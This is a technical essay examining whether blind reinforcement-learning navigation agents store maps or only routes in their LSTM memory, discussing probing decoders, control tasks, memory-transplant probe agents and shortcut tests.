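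To detect either kind, the network has to compare the new position with the previous one. Each observation contains only the current position, so the previous one must come from the hidden state. The network also needs to take the last action into account, because a turn leaves the position unchanged too. Finally, it has to work out how much of the movement was forward. If the position changed by Δx and Δy while the heading was θ, the forward progress was

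Δx cos θ + Δy sin θ,

which is 0.19 m in the sliding example instead of the intended 0.25 m.

Wijmans and colleagues do not state whether their agents could slide along walls. Sliding was standard in 2019, when *Sim2Real Predictivity* described trained agents that exploited it to take paths that appeared to run through walls. The simulator still allows sliding by default, according to *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), but researchers now commonly switch it off. When Pham and colleagues tested six published agents that use cameras to follow spoken-style instructions, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points without sliding. The blind agent's success may also depend on this setting, since it touches walls so often.

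The setting also affects how much an agent can learn from a collision. A full stop shows only that something is in front of the agent, whereas the direction of a slide shows the wall's orientation. But slides are easier to miss. When Pham and colleagues counted a collision only if the agent had barely moved, they missed all contact in 78% to 88% of the episodes that contained any. An agent that can slide therefore has to measure its steps rather than just check whether it has stopped.

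### Finding the collision signal in the hidden state

Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the agent's hidden state contains information about whether its last action caused a collision. They trained a decoder on 1 million steps to detect these collisions. It was the simplest kind of decoder, which multiplies each of the hidden state's 3,072 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The navigation network stayed frozen, so training the decoder could not add collision information to the hidden state. The decoder was right 98% of the time on buildings held out from training.

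Wijmans and colleagues then retrained the decoder with a penalty on its weights, which pushes it to rely on as few numbers as possible. The ten numbers with the largest weights were enough for an accuracy of 96%. They call these ten collision-detection neurons. When they plotted the ten numbers in two dimensions, using a method that keeps similar states close together, four clusters appeared. One contained collisions, another forward steps without a collision, and the remaining two turns.

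The blind agent's network receives its previous action as an input, so it can tell turns from forward steps without inferring anything. However, it had to learn to distinguish successful forward steps from failed ones without collision labels. Engineers usually train this ability directly. For example, the camera agent in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a separate collision predictor, which learned from labels that marked each forward step as a collision or not.

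Wijmans and colleagues compare the 98% with the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a weak baseline if collisions are uncommon. If one step in five caused a collision, a decoder that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. They do not report how often the agent collided, so it is unclear how much better their decoder is than one that always answers "no".

A more informative baseline would be a network with random weights led along the same paths. Wijmans and colleagues used this control in other experiments in the paper but do not report it for collisions. An untrained LSTM also mixes the last action with recent positions, and a decoder might recover some of the collisions from it. It probably would not recover all of them easily, because calculating forward progress involves multiplying changes in position by functions of the heading, and a decoder that only computes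 a weighted sum cannot do this multiplication. The high accuracy suggests that the trained network does much of the calculation, but without the control we cannot tell how much of this ability came from training.

The decoder predicts only whether the latest action caused a collision, which can be determined from the last two positions and the last action. A network could therefore pass the test perfectly without remembering any wall for more than a moment. The test establishes that the agent has a collision signal that could be used to build a map, but to build one, the agent would also have to store where the collisions happened. Wijmans and colleagues report no experiment in which they switched off these ten units, so it is unclear whether the agent uses them to steer.

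### How far back the memory reaches

Even a very simple record of past collisions can help an agent. Pham and colleagues wrote a program that stored the agent's position and heading whenever a forward step failed, and turned the agent away if it was about to try the same step again. With sliding switched off, this raised one camera agent's success rate from 50.5% to 57.6%. The stored list is a very sparse map of obstacles that requires only position readings and the agent's own actions, but it includes only walls the agent has already hit.

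To find out how long the blind agent retains useful information, Wijmans and colleagues restricted its memory to the last k steps. At every step they cleared the network's hidden state and fed it the k most recent observations in order before the agent acted. With k = 1, the agent reached almost none of its goals. Performance improved until k was about 1,000, half the maximum length of an episode. In 1,000 steps the agent travels 89 m on average, about three times the distance to the farthest goal in the test by the shortest route.

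The gains at high values of k come only from long episodes. If an agent reaches its goal in 300 steps, a memory limit of 500 steps removes nothing. The experiment therefore suggests that information from near the beginning still helps on trips lasting many hundreds of steps, but it does not imply that the agent needs 1,000 steps of memory for an ordinary trip.

Apart from removing information, the restriction also puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation. During training, the hidden state was empty only at the start of an episode, when the agent's position was zero. Under the restriction, the network repeatedly started from an empty state in the middle of a building. This mismatch probably explains part of the failure at k = 1, because simply turning towards the goal and walking requires no memory and still reaches 12% of the goals. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted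 agent operates outside its training conditions and that the method is too imprecise to measure the exact length of its memory.

Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained new agents with a fixed memory limit. These did better than the original agent did under the same limit, which confirms that the sudden restriction had caused some of the original agent's drop in performance. Longer memories again helped overall, but even agents with 256 steps did not match the agent with unlimited memory. Training with longer limits required too much computation, since a limit of 128 steps already took 128 times as much. The new agents' performance also did not rise steadily with the limit. The researchers suspect that their training method, which in effect processed larger batches of data as the limit grew, worked less well for long memories. If so, poorer training may also explain some of the remaining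 gap at 256 steps.

An agent can remember something for a long time without storing much detail. A robot using Bug2 to walk around a large obstacle for 600 steps must remember its hit-point the whole time, but the hit-point is only a pair of coordinates. The blind agent might likewise keep a few important points from the distant past, or it might keep the shapes of whole rooms. Both could produce the same improvement as k increases, because the experiment measures the age of the information, not its content.

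## Decoding floor plans from an agent's memory

To find out what an agent's memory contains, researchers train a decoder, a separate network that takes the agent's frozen hidden state and outputs some fact about the world. The collision detector described above was a simple decoder with a yes-or-no output. A decoder can also output a whole floor plan, but then it is harder to tell whether a correct answer came from the agent's memory or from the decoder itself.

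If a decoder draws a corridor with a wall on either side after an agent has walked 8 m in a straight line, the drawing doesn't show how much of the corridor was in the agent's hidden state. The hidden state may have contained both walls, or one wall, with the decoder adding the other. It may also have contained only the straight path, if the decoder had learned from hundreds of other houses that long straight paths usually run along corridors.

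Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, described the same problem in research on language models. They point out that if a list of numbers preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough decoder with enough training examples can learn any task from it. Even if the blind agent's hidden state preserved only its inputs, without representing walls, a good decoder could find every failed step and use those to work out where the walls are.

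### Safeguards

Researchers routinely take two precautions. They freeze the agent's network, as in the collision experiment, and they test in buildings new to both the agent and the decoder.

The untrained-memory control is a network with random weights led along the trained agent's path. If its hidden state is as informative about the floor plan as the trained agent's, then learning to navigate did not improve the memory.

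Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a decoder can achieve by memorising. They studied decoders that read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, a decoder can learn them only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

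A linear decoder, which only computes weighted sums, reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A decoder with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because the second decoder could learn almost any labelling, its slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy on parts of speech almost unchanged, at 97.2%. Penalising large weights and using fewer training examples could also raise selectivity, but dropout, the most popular restriction at the time, did not do so consistently.

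Control tasks remain a common check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, describes them as a baseline for decoder accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the decoder can be responsible for success on random labels, because its new kind of decoder scored 74.5% on them. That score made the decoder look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Hidden states that identify each word clearly may make any labelling easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the correct labels can be encoded using the hidden states. This measure accounts for the decoder's errors and also for either its complexity or the amount of data it needs.

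Assigning random labels to individual words does not carry over directly to navigation. A decoder can memorise those labels because the same words occur in training and testing, but the test buildings are new, so memorising a random floor plan for each training building would not help it. Shuffling real labels is a better model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states from successive positions in a chain of reasoning, and one of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) exchanges the labels of whole sequences, after which the decoders do no better than they could from position in the sequence alone. For a navigation agent, one could similarly pair each hidden state with the floor plan from another episode of similar length. The decoder could still learn what houses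 generally look like, but nothing about the particular house.

Wijmans and colleagues used different safeguards for the three kinds of decoder in their blind-agent study:

| Safeguard | Collisions | Floor plan | Past and future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen hidden state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buildings new to agent and decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Untrained-memory control | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
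| Hidden states from other episodes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Random labels | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Small decoder | Yes, weighted sum only | No, 512 hidden units and further layers | No, 256 and 128 hidden units |

### From 3,072 numbers to a floor plan

The floor-plan decoder takes the 3,072 numbers of the hidden state at the end of an episode and produces a top-down grid of 96 by 96 cells. It first converts the hidden state into 4,608 numbers, arranged as 128 grids of 6 by 6 cells. Four stages then each double the resolution, reaching 96 cells per side. The layers in these stages combine neighbouring cells and also receive each cell's coordinates. The decoder outputs two scores for each cell, one for free and one for blocked.

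Wijmans and colleagues trained the decoder on episodes in the agent's training buildings, using 30 evenly spaced hidden states from each episode. They tested it on the final hidden states of 5,000 episodes in new buildings. The decoder had to predict only cells within 2.5 m of a place the agent had visited.

They scored the predictions by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of cells that are free in both the true and the predicted plan by the number that are free in at least one of them. Suppose 40 cells are truly free and the decoder marks 30 as free, 18 of them correctly. The union contains 40 + 30 − 18 = 52 cells, so the IoU is 18/52, or about 35%. If the scored area has 100 cells, the decoder has labelled 66 of them correctly, 18 free and 48 blocked. IoU is stricter because it gives no credit for correctly labelled blocked cells.

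The average IoU was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with the untrained control's. The difference is too large and consistent to be chance, so training changed what the hidden state retains. The untrained network received the same observations, including the goal's coordinates and the agent's final position. Since the start is always the origin, even a hidden state dominated by the last few steps would contain both ends of the route. The trained agent's advantage therefore probably comes from what it retained about the route between them.

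The score is still low in absolute terms. In an average episode, about two-thirds of the cells that were free in either plan were free in only one of them. It is also unclear what an uninformed guess would score, and Wijmans and colleagues do not report the score of a fixed guess, such as marking everything near the path as free. In the example above, marking all 100 cells as free would give an IoU of 40%, higher than the example decoder's 35%. The control's 12.5% may not be the best a decoder can do without information about the building. During training, errors on blocked cells counted three times as much as errors on free ones, which encourages a decoder to mark uncertain cells as blocked and lowers its IoU when the hidden state contains little useful information.

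A comparison with a decoder that receives the agent's true path would be even more useful. Suppose an agent walks 10 m down the middle of a corridor 2 m wide. A decoder that marked a 1 m wide strip along the path as free would cover 10 of the corridor's 20 m² and have an IoU of 50% without locating either wall. Real routes are less simple, but a memory of the route could account for a good part of the 32.5%.

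The example plans suggest that the decoder does more than widen the agent's path. When the agent had moved close to one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, indicating a corridor, whether or not the agent had touched the second wall. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that such predictions also require regularities in houses, so the agent's memory is necessary but not sufficient for them.

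These regularities could come from the decoder or from the agent. The decoder trained on many floor plans and may have learned that corridors have two sides, so it could complete the plan when the agent had recorded only one wall. But the agent had also trained in hundreds of buildings, and its weights may have led it to store an expected second wall in its hidden state. Its memory would then include a guess about floor it had not visited, which would be closer to a map. The IoU would be the same in both cases. A smaller decoder would be less able to add regularities of its own, but the study does not report results for decoders of different sizes.

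### Past and future positions

Wijmans and colleagues also trained decoders to work out where the agent had been and where it would go. If s_t is the agent's position at step t, the decoder receives the hidden state at that step and has to predict the displacement s_{t+k} − s_t. A negative k refers to the past and a positive k to the future. They trained a separate decoder for each value of k and measured the relative error,

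|ŝ_{t+k} − s_{t+k}| / |s_{t+k} − s_t|,

where ŝ_{t+k} is the predicted position. If the agent was 4 m away and the decoder is off by 1 m, the relative error is 0.25. A decoder that always answered that the agent had not moved would have a relative error of exactly 1.

Decoders that predicted the agent's position 100 steps earlier from its hidden state had a relative error of 0.55 and an average absolute error of 1.0 m. For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders on hidden states from other episodes, and these decoders had a relative error of 1.0 and an absolute error of 3.2 m. The trained agent's hidden state therefore contains a good deal of information about where it was 100 steps earlier.

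Some of this information may not be a record of the path. The hidden state also contains the agent's current position and heading, and the agent always starts at the origin. An agent that is now 10 m from the start was probably somewhat nearer to it 100 steps ago, so a decoder can guess the earlier position without any record of the steps in between. The comparison with other episodes does not rule out such guesses, because it removes the current position along with everything else. A decoder given only the current position, heading and goal would show how much these guesses contribute.

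Predictions of the agent's future position were better than the comparison at 10 steps ahead, but over longer periods their relative error was worse than chance and their absolute error was about the same as chance. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this to backtracking. Suppose an agent enters a dead end, turns around, and after 100 steps is only 0.5 m from where it started. If the decoder had predicted 4 m of progress in that direction, its absolute error would be an ordinary 3.5 m, but its relative error would be 7.

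The agent is unlikely to have stored this detour in advance. It was trained to reach the goal quickly, so it would probably have avoided the dead end if its hidden state had already encoded it. The decoder's failure to predict the backtracking shows that any map in the agent's memory does not reliably include obstacles ahead. It also suggests that the decoder's forecasts are based largely on an expectation of steady progress.

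*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes a similar test for recurrent agents in arenas not used in their training. Linear decoders predict an agent's past and future positions from its hidden state. Some use coordinates fixed to the origin and others use coordinates relative to the agent's body, so comparing them can indicate which frame the agent uses. The decoders learn from the first 75% of each episode and predict positions in the rest. This is a weaker test than using new buildings, as in the blind-agent study, because the decoders' training and test data come from the same arena.

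Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, trained a fast-moving robot with a camera and range sensors for PointGoal navigation. A linear decoder predicted the robot's position from its hidden state over the next 20 steps, about 6 seconds, with an error of 0.77 m in new simulated buildings. The error fell to 0.44 m when the decoder also received the goal and the action taken just before each predicted moment. Part of that improvement is unsurprising, because for every step after the first, the robot had not yet taken that action when the hidden state was recorded. Janny and colleagues conclude that the memory contains plans over a short to medium horizon, but they found no evidence of correct long-term plans. In one of their examples, which resembles the blind agent's dead ends, the robot headed into a passage that a person could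 have recognised as blocked.

### Why excursions are harder to decode

Many of the blind agent's paths contain excursions, which are rough loops that bring the agent no nearer its goal. Wijmans and colleagues marked excursions by hand in 216 test episodes and found at least one in about 62% of them. The average excursion lasted 101 steps and covered 8.23 m. The position decoders made larger relative errors on steps within excursions than on other steps.

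They also trained a second decoder, with the same design as the floor-plan decoder, to mark every place the agent had visited. In the example they show, its predictions were less confident along the excursion than along the rest of the path. They conclude that the agent forgets excursions and mainly remembers what matters for reaching the goal.

Part of the difference in error may come from the measure, which divides the error by the agent's distance from its earlier position. On a direct stretch, the agent may have been 8 m away 100 steps ago, so an error of 1 m gives a relative error of 0.125. On a loop, it may have been only 2 m away, and the same error gives 0.5. Loops are also harder to guess from general expectations. For the comparison, Wijmans and colleagues chose direct stretches with no excursion between the two moments, where assuming steady progress works well. The second decoder's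 lower confidence does not depend on dividing by distance, but it is a single example, and that decoder could also have learned that most paths make steady progress.

If the forgetting is real, it fits two accounts of what the agent stores. The agent may keep a selective map, storing walls and open floor near the useful route and discarding those it met on a fruitless detour. Or it may store the sequence of places from start to goal with the loops cut out, which need not include any floor beside the route. A simple mechanism could remove the loops. When the agent returns to a place it has already passed, its hidden state might return to nearly the same values as before and retain little information about the loop.

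Remembering a dead end helps the agent avoid entering it again while the agent is still looking for a way through, but is of little use once the agent has found a way around. A selective map should retain the detour into the dead end until the search is over and then lose it, whereas a cleaned-up route record might lose it as soon as the agent returned to where the detour began. Comparing the two would require decoding the same detour at several later moments, and separating episodes in which the agent was still stuck from those in which it had moved on. Wijmans and colleagues measured the error at different distances into the past, but they did not separate the episodes in this way.

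I would not favour the map over the cleaned-up route as an account of the agent's memory on the decoding evidence alone. The floor-plan decoder has to predict only cells close to the path, so a remembered route plus common patterns in house layouts could produce much of its accuracy. The two accounts differ on floor that the agent never crossed, such as the diagonal of a room whose walls it followed. A selective map might mark the diagonal as open, while a route record would lead back along the walls.

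### Layouts decoded in later studies

The robot study by Janny and colleagues comes closest to repeating the floor-plan experiment. They trained a decoder on simulated buildings to draw a floor plan of the 3 m by 3 m area around the robot from its hidden state, then tested it in their own building, both in simulation and with the real robot. When they combined the plans from many moments, the result matched the true layout well, even around doors and transparent walls.

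This is good evidence that the hidden state contains information about the robot's immediate surroundings. It is weaker evidence for a remembered layout, because the square extends only 1.5 m in each direction and the robot's sensors already cover much of it. The decoder made large errors in the sensors' dead zone, the area near the robot that they cannot measure. The robot often sees a spot before it enters the dead zone, so a precise record of earlier readings might have reduced these errors. Janny and colleagues report no control with an untrained memory, and a random network's hidden state would also carry recent sensor readings. The robot's training also included an auxiliary loss on the goal's position relative to its body, so reward was not the only pressure to store spatial information. Wijmans and colleagues got mixed results when they applied their own floor-plan decoder to an agent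 with a depth camera.

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Jin and Jia, 2025) examined agents in mazes of 10 by 10 cells. The agent saw only the 3 by 3 block of cells around it and received sparse rewards. Whenever it reached the goal, it returned to the start with its hidden state intact, so it could use what it had learned when it tried again. In 10,000 new mazes, it reached the goal 96% of the time, and the routes it took in its final attempts were close to the shortest possible.

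Jin and Jia compared the hidden state with the agent's path rather than with the maze's layout. They turned each path into a small grey image that was brightest along the path and faded with distance from it. They then used canonical correlation analysis to look for weighted sums of the numbers in the hidden state that correlated with weighted sums of the image's pixels. The first ten pairs each had a correlation above 0.8, and disturbing the corresponding parts of the hidden state halved the agent's success. The hidden state thus reflects the direction and shape of the path. But the images contain no walls, so the results are as consistent with a record of the route as with a map. Many of the hidden states also came from periods when the agent was repeating a nearly optimal loop, so the path and the planned movements were almost the same.

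The choice of decoder can greatly affect a decoded map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model agent that moves through a grid, and uses decoders to predict what each cell contains from the model's internal numbers. On 11 by 11 grids, a decoder with a hidden layer identified 75.7% of the cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear decoder. The paper concludes that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. That may be right, but a more flexible decoder can also compute more of the map itself, and the accuracy alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

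The decoder recovered the agent's and the goal's positions most reliably, although it often marked several neighbouring cells instead of one. It recovered the walls in much less detail. The memory resembles a selective map in that the most useful facts are the easiest to recover, but an agent that stored only its own position and the goal's would have little more than a vector to the goal.

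## Shortcuts taken with another agent's memory

The floor-plan decoder could not distinguish a remembered layout from a remembered route. Researchers can also examine a memory by testing which routes it lets an animal or agent take, as Menzel did with chimpanzees. According to a grant summary on the website Grantome, a chimpanzee was carried along as it watched an experimenter hide up to 18 piles of food in a one-acre field. Several minutes later, it found most of the piles by a route close to the shortest possible.

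Wijmans and colleagues adapted this idea in their 2023 study of blind agents. In their version, a second agent uses the first agent's memory, whereas the chimpanzee used its own.

### The transplant

The first agent is the blind agent described above, which knows its position but can detect walls only by walking into them. It travels from a start S to a goal T in a building it has never entered. When it has stopped at T, the experimenters copy all 3,072 numbers of its hidden state into another network, the probe agent. Instead of starting empty, the probe agent begins with

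(h_0, c_0) of the probe agent = (h_end, c_end) of the first agent.

It then has to travel through the same building, either from S to T again or from T back to S.

The probe agent has the same sensors, network design and reward as the first agent and trained in the same buildings, but it has its own weights. It needs separate weights because the numbers in a hidden state have no fixed meaning, and a network that had never encountered such states could do little with them. During training, the probe agent started its episodes with hidden states left by the first agent, so it could learn which patterns in them helped it reach its goal sooner. The first agent received no training signal from the probe agent's trips, so it had no incentive to store anything for a successor.

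Both agents use the same coordinates, so S is still the origin when the probe agent sets out. The probe agent also starts with the heading the first agent had on arriving at T, even when it starts at S. Wijmans and colleagues tested both agents in new buildings, so anything the probe agent knew about the building at the start had to come from the transplanted memory or from the starting position and heading.

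### How much the memory helps

The first agent had an SPL of 0.629 on trips from S to T. The probe agent, given the first agent's memory, reached 0.850 on the same trips. Erik Wijmans recalled in a May 2023 Georgia Tech news article, *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory*, that the results surprised him so much that he first suspected a mistake in the experimental design.

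The difference of 0.22 overstates what the memory contributes. For a fairer comparison, Wijmans and colleagues gave other probe agents either an empty starting memory or the untrained-memory control. Compared with either control, the trained agent's memory raised SPL by about 0.13 and the success rate by about 4 percentage points. The control probe agents must therefore have had an SPL of about 0.72, well above the first agent's 0.629, even though they started with no useful memory.

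Part of the controls' lead over the first agent comes from excluded failures. The experimenters dropped 50 of the 1,008 test episodes for the probe agents because the first agent never reached T in them, which left no completed trip to repeat. Those episodes still count as zeros in the first agent's average. Without them, its SPL would be about 0.629/0.951 = 0.66, which accounts for 0.03 of the 0.09 by which the controls outscored it.

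Wijmans and colleagues do not explain the remaining 0.06. The starting heading may have helped. They say the probe agent with an empty memory has no more information than the first agent had at the start, but its compass reading also reveals which way the first agent was facing when it arrived at T. If T lies to the north and the first agent arrived facing south, the way in is probably on the far side. The probe agents also trained only on trips that the first agent had completed, which may have made their training more effective.

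The comparison with the controls avoids these problems as long as each control probe agent was trained with its own kind of memory. The paper does not state this outright, but it is likely, because a probe agent trained with useful memories would be unlikely to have outscored the first agent after losing them.

Most of the gain over the controls came from shorter routes. Four additional successes in a hundred episodes can raise the average SPL by at most 0.04, but the gain was 0.13. The results come from five pairs of agents and probe agents, so they do not depend on one lucky training run.

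Wijmans and colleagues note that the best agents with cameras reach an SPL of about 0.84 on this task, and conclude that a blind agent's memories are as valuable as vision. They are comparing camera agents that are new to the building with a probe agent that has the memory of one that already found a way through.

### The way back

The transplanted memory was equally useful from S to T and from T to S, within the margin of error. This rules out the simplest kind of route memory, a recording of the first agent's movements for the probe agent to replay. Such a recording would begin with the movements that were right at S, so a probe agent starting at T would have to run it backwards and swap left and right turns. That is difficult for a network that reads its memory forwards one step at a time.

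A route stored as positions has no such problem. If the memory contains the points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (6, 8), the probe agent can visit them in either order and use its position sensor to detect when it has reached each one. The equal performance is therefore evidence that the memory stores places rather than movements, but the memory could still be a route, stored as a list of places along a path.

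### Leaving out loops and crossing new floor

A probe agent can save distance by skipping an excursion or by cutting across floor that the first agent never touched. Skipping an excursion requires only a record of the useful part of the old path, but the probe agent can't cut across new floor safely without some expectation that the floor is open.

Wijmans and colleagues measured both by comparing the two paths. Let D(A→B) be the average distance from the points on path A to the nearest point on path B, measured along walkable floor. Their measure of excursion removal is

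D(first→probe) − D(probe→first).

For example, suppose the first agent walks 10 m straight to its goal, except for a side trip 4 m down a corridor and back, and the probe agent walks straight there. The side trip makes up 8 m of the first agent's 18 m path and is on average 2 m from the probe agent's path, so D(first→probe) is 8 · 2/18 = 0.89 m. Every point on the probe agent's path also lies on the first agent's path, so D(probe→first) is 0 and the excursion removal is 0.89 m.

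| Memory at the start | SPL, S to T | Excursion removal, S to T | Excursion removal, T to S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 0.72 | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| From an untrained network | about 0.72 | 0.23 m | 0.25 m |
| From the trained first agent | 0.850 | 0.52 m | 0.51 m |

The trained agent's memory more than doubled the excursion removal. This fits the decoding results, in which excursions were harder to recover than the rest of the path. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the probe agent skips many excursions because the trained agent has forgotten them.

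The 0.21 m for an empty memory shows again that the control probe agents had some advantage over the first agent. Swapping the two paths reverses the sign of the measure, so if the two agents had wandered equally often, the positive and negative values would have roughly cancelled out over many episodes.

Excursion removal can also be positive for shortcuts that involve no excursion. If the first agent follows two walls of a room for 6 m and 8 m and the probe agent takes the 10 m diagonal, D(first→probe) is 2.4 m and D(probe→first) is about 1.7 m, so the measure is about 0.7 m. Some of the 0.52 m may therefore come from diagonals, and the measure does not separate the distance they save from the distance saved by skipping excursions.

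Wijmans and colleagues used D(probe→first) alone, the probe agent's average distance from the nearest point on the first agent's path, to test whether probe agents went where the first agent had not. It would be zero if the probe agent stayed on the first agent's path. They calculated it for episodes in which the first agent's SPL was below its average of 0.629, since a nearly perfect route leaves little to improve. The average distance was 0.32 m on trips from S to T and 0.55 m on trips from T to S. The distances were smaller when the first agent had taken a more efficient route.

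An average of 0.32 m is only slightly more than one forward step. A probe agent could produce nearly the same figure by retracing the whole route a step further from the wall, or by taking the 10 m diagonal on one trip in five and following the old path exactly on the others. Only the diagonal would be the kind of shortcut a map makes possible. Wijmans and colleagues show an example of a probe agent crossing unvisited floor and report that probe agents rarely follow walls, so real shortcuts probably occur, but the average does not indicate how common they are.

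The paper also does not report this distance for the controls. A probe agent with an empty memory does not know the old path and will often leave it, so its distance might well be larger than 0.32 m. Distance from the old path is evidence of a useful memory only if the new route is also shorter, but the paper reports the distance and the saving as separate averages. A more direct measure would be how many metres the agent saves on stretches that cross new floor, for each of the three kinds of memory.

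### Navigating from memory alone

In the main experiment, the probe agent always receives its position, and it can discover walls that are missing from the memory by bumping into them. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained probe agents whose position and heading readings were always zero. These agents had to track their movements by path integration, starting from whatever the transplanted memory contained. Movements in this simulator are exact, so unexpected collisions were the main risk to their position estimates.

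Training these agents required a modified reward. The experimenters expressed progress as a fraction of the distance to the goal and added a reward for turning towards the shortest route. Without the turning reward, the agents had trouble learning to turn around at T.

The agents succeeded mainly on trips with a shortest route of up to about 5 m. Returning from T to S was easier than going from S to T, because an agent at T faces away from the direction it came from. It can make progress by turning around and walking straight ahead, which requires hardly any memory of the building. At S, the agent can't work out its first move from its heading in this way.

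On short trips from S to T, the agents may have needed very little information from the memory. Wijmans and colleagues describe the agents as working from only the memory and their previous action, but when listing changes to the main experiment, they mention the position and heading readings and not the goal's coordinates. If the agents still received those coordinates, they could have recovered their initial heading from the memory and walked straight towards a nearby goal. If they did not, the memory must also have contained the position of T relative to S. In either case, a vector to the goal might be enough for many trips of this length. The paper reports no results for an empty memory in this experiment, which therefore adds less to the case for a map than the main experiment does.

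### From a useful memory to a map

Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the first agent's memory contains "anticipatory inferences about previously unexplored spaces being navigable", such as the middle of a room whose walls the agent followed. This conclusion holds only if the memory is useful because of what the first agent learned to store, the stored information goes beyond its route, and the guesses about unexplored space are in the memory rather than in the probe agent's weights.

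The controls establish the first of these requirements well. Probe agents with an empty memory did much worse, although they started with the same heading and trained in the same buildings, so neither the heading nor a general knowledge of houses can explain the gain of 0.13 by itself. Memory from an untrained network was no better than an empty one, although that network had received the same observations along the same path. This answers the objection that any LSTM would preserve a usable record of a trip.

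None of the controls shows that the first agent could use the memory in the same way. The probe agent was an entire navigation network trained to use these hidden states, and it may have learned to extract facts that the first agent does not use in its own decisions. It resembles a flexible decoder that outputs a route instead of a drawing. Menzel's chimpanzee relied on its own memory, so a closer equivalent would be to leave the first agent's memory intact at T and send the same agent back to S. The result would need careful interpretation, because the first agent never started a training episode with a full memory. Jin and Jia's maze agents did keep their hidden states between attempts, but they had trained that way from the beginning.

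A compressed route could explain much of the gain without a map. Suppose the first agent's hidden state stores only a few positions along its successful path, without the loops. The probe agent could then head for each position in turn, following the path in either direction. It would avoid the dead ends and take shorter routes than a probe agent with an empty memory.

Such a record could even lead the probe agent across floor that the first agent never crossed. If the first agent walked 6 m and then 8 m along two walls, but its memory lost the corner between them, the straight line from one remembered position to the next is the 10 m diagonal. The probe agent would take this diagonal because it is the direct way, even though the memory contains nothing about the middle of the room, and in most houses the way would be clear. The probe agent could also have learned, from training in hundreds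 of buildings, when a straight line between two points on such a path is likely to be free. The controls rule out knowledge of houses as the sole explanation, but not knowledge of houses combined with a remembered route.

Collisions might help show whether the probe agent knows that a shortcut is clear or is only guessing. A probe agent whose memory marked the middle of the room as free should bump into furniture there less often than one that headed straight for the next remembered position. Wijmans and colleagues report neither collisions on these stretches nor a control in which the probe agent receives the first agent's path as a plain list of positions with the loops removed. If a probe agent trained with such lists also reached 0.850, there would be no need to assume that the memory contains anything beyond the route.

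Another missing control is to give the probe agent a memory from a different building. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) reports a similar test on agents that carry a written summary of their experience from one part of a task to the next. In a task with keys and doors, the experimenters replaced each agent's summary with one from another run, in which the key was in a different place. On their next attempt, these agents went to the other run's key location far more often than agents with their own summary or a cleared one. They also opened fewer doors over the rest of the task than agents with a cleared summary, so having the wrong summary was worse than having none. If a blind probe agent with a memory from another house turned towards doorways that exist only in that house, this would confirm that it follows specific places in the memory, but not whether those places form a route or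 a layout.

A different destination could show more clearly whether the memory holds a record of the route or the layout of the room. Every probe agent travelled between S and T, the two ends of the path that the memory came from. An experimenter could instead send the probe agent to a third point, such as the far corner of a room that the first agent had only skirted. A route record would help it as far as the nearest point on the old path, and from there it would have to search like any blind agent. A memory of the layout would also shorten the last stretch.

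## Shortcut and detour tests in other trained agents

The probe agents had to learn to read memories formed by another network, but in most shortcut tests an agent relies on its own memory. The agent learns a long route to a goal, and the experimenter then opens a shorter one and records which route the agent takes. In a detour test, the experimenter blocks the usual route and the agent has to find another.

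### When a shortcut is evidence of a map

A short route is evidence of a map only if the agent could not have found it by simpler means. The route must be new, because an agent that has walked it before may just be repeating it. The goal must be out of sight when the agent chooses its route, and there must be no beacon, a landmark at or near the goal that the agent can walk towards without knowing the layout.

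Finally, training must not have rewarded that shortcut. If an agent has passed through a certain door thousands of times, its weights may make it turn there regardless of what it remembers from the current episode. This matters more for networks than for animals, because a network may train for tens of thousands of episodes in one maze.

These four conditions do not rule out a goal vector, because an agent that remembers the direction and distance of its goal does not need to see the goal or a landmark beside it.

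### One new door and four agents

Suppose a wall separates two rooms. The agent starts at S in the western room, and its goal G is an unmarked spot 4 m due east, in the other room. The wall runs midway between S and G, and its only opening is 6 m to the north, so the agent walks 6 m north, 4 m east and 6 m south, 16 m in all. After the agent has made several such trips, the experimenter opens a door in the wall directly between S and G, and the agent can see from S that it is open.

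An agent that repeats its route ignores the new door and walks 16 m. An agent that follows a goal vector and steers around obstacles heads east through the door and arrives after 4 m. An agent with a graph of places has links only for passages it has used, so it also walks 16 m. An agent with an occupancy map changes the cells at the door from blocked to free. Its map already shows open floor on the far side, so it finds the 4 m route.

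The test cannot distinguish an agent with an occupancy map from one that follows a goal vector and may know nothing about walls, because both can use the door. It also cannot distinguish an agent that repeats a route from one with a graph of the whole building, because both can ignore the door.

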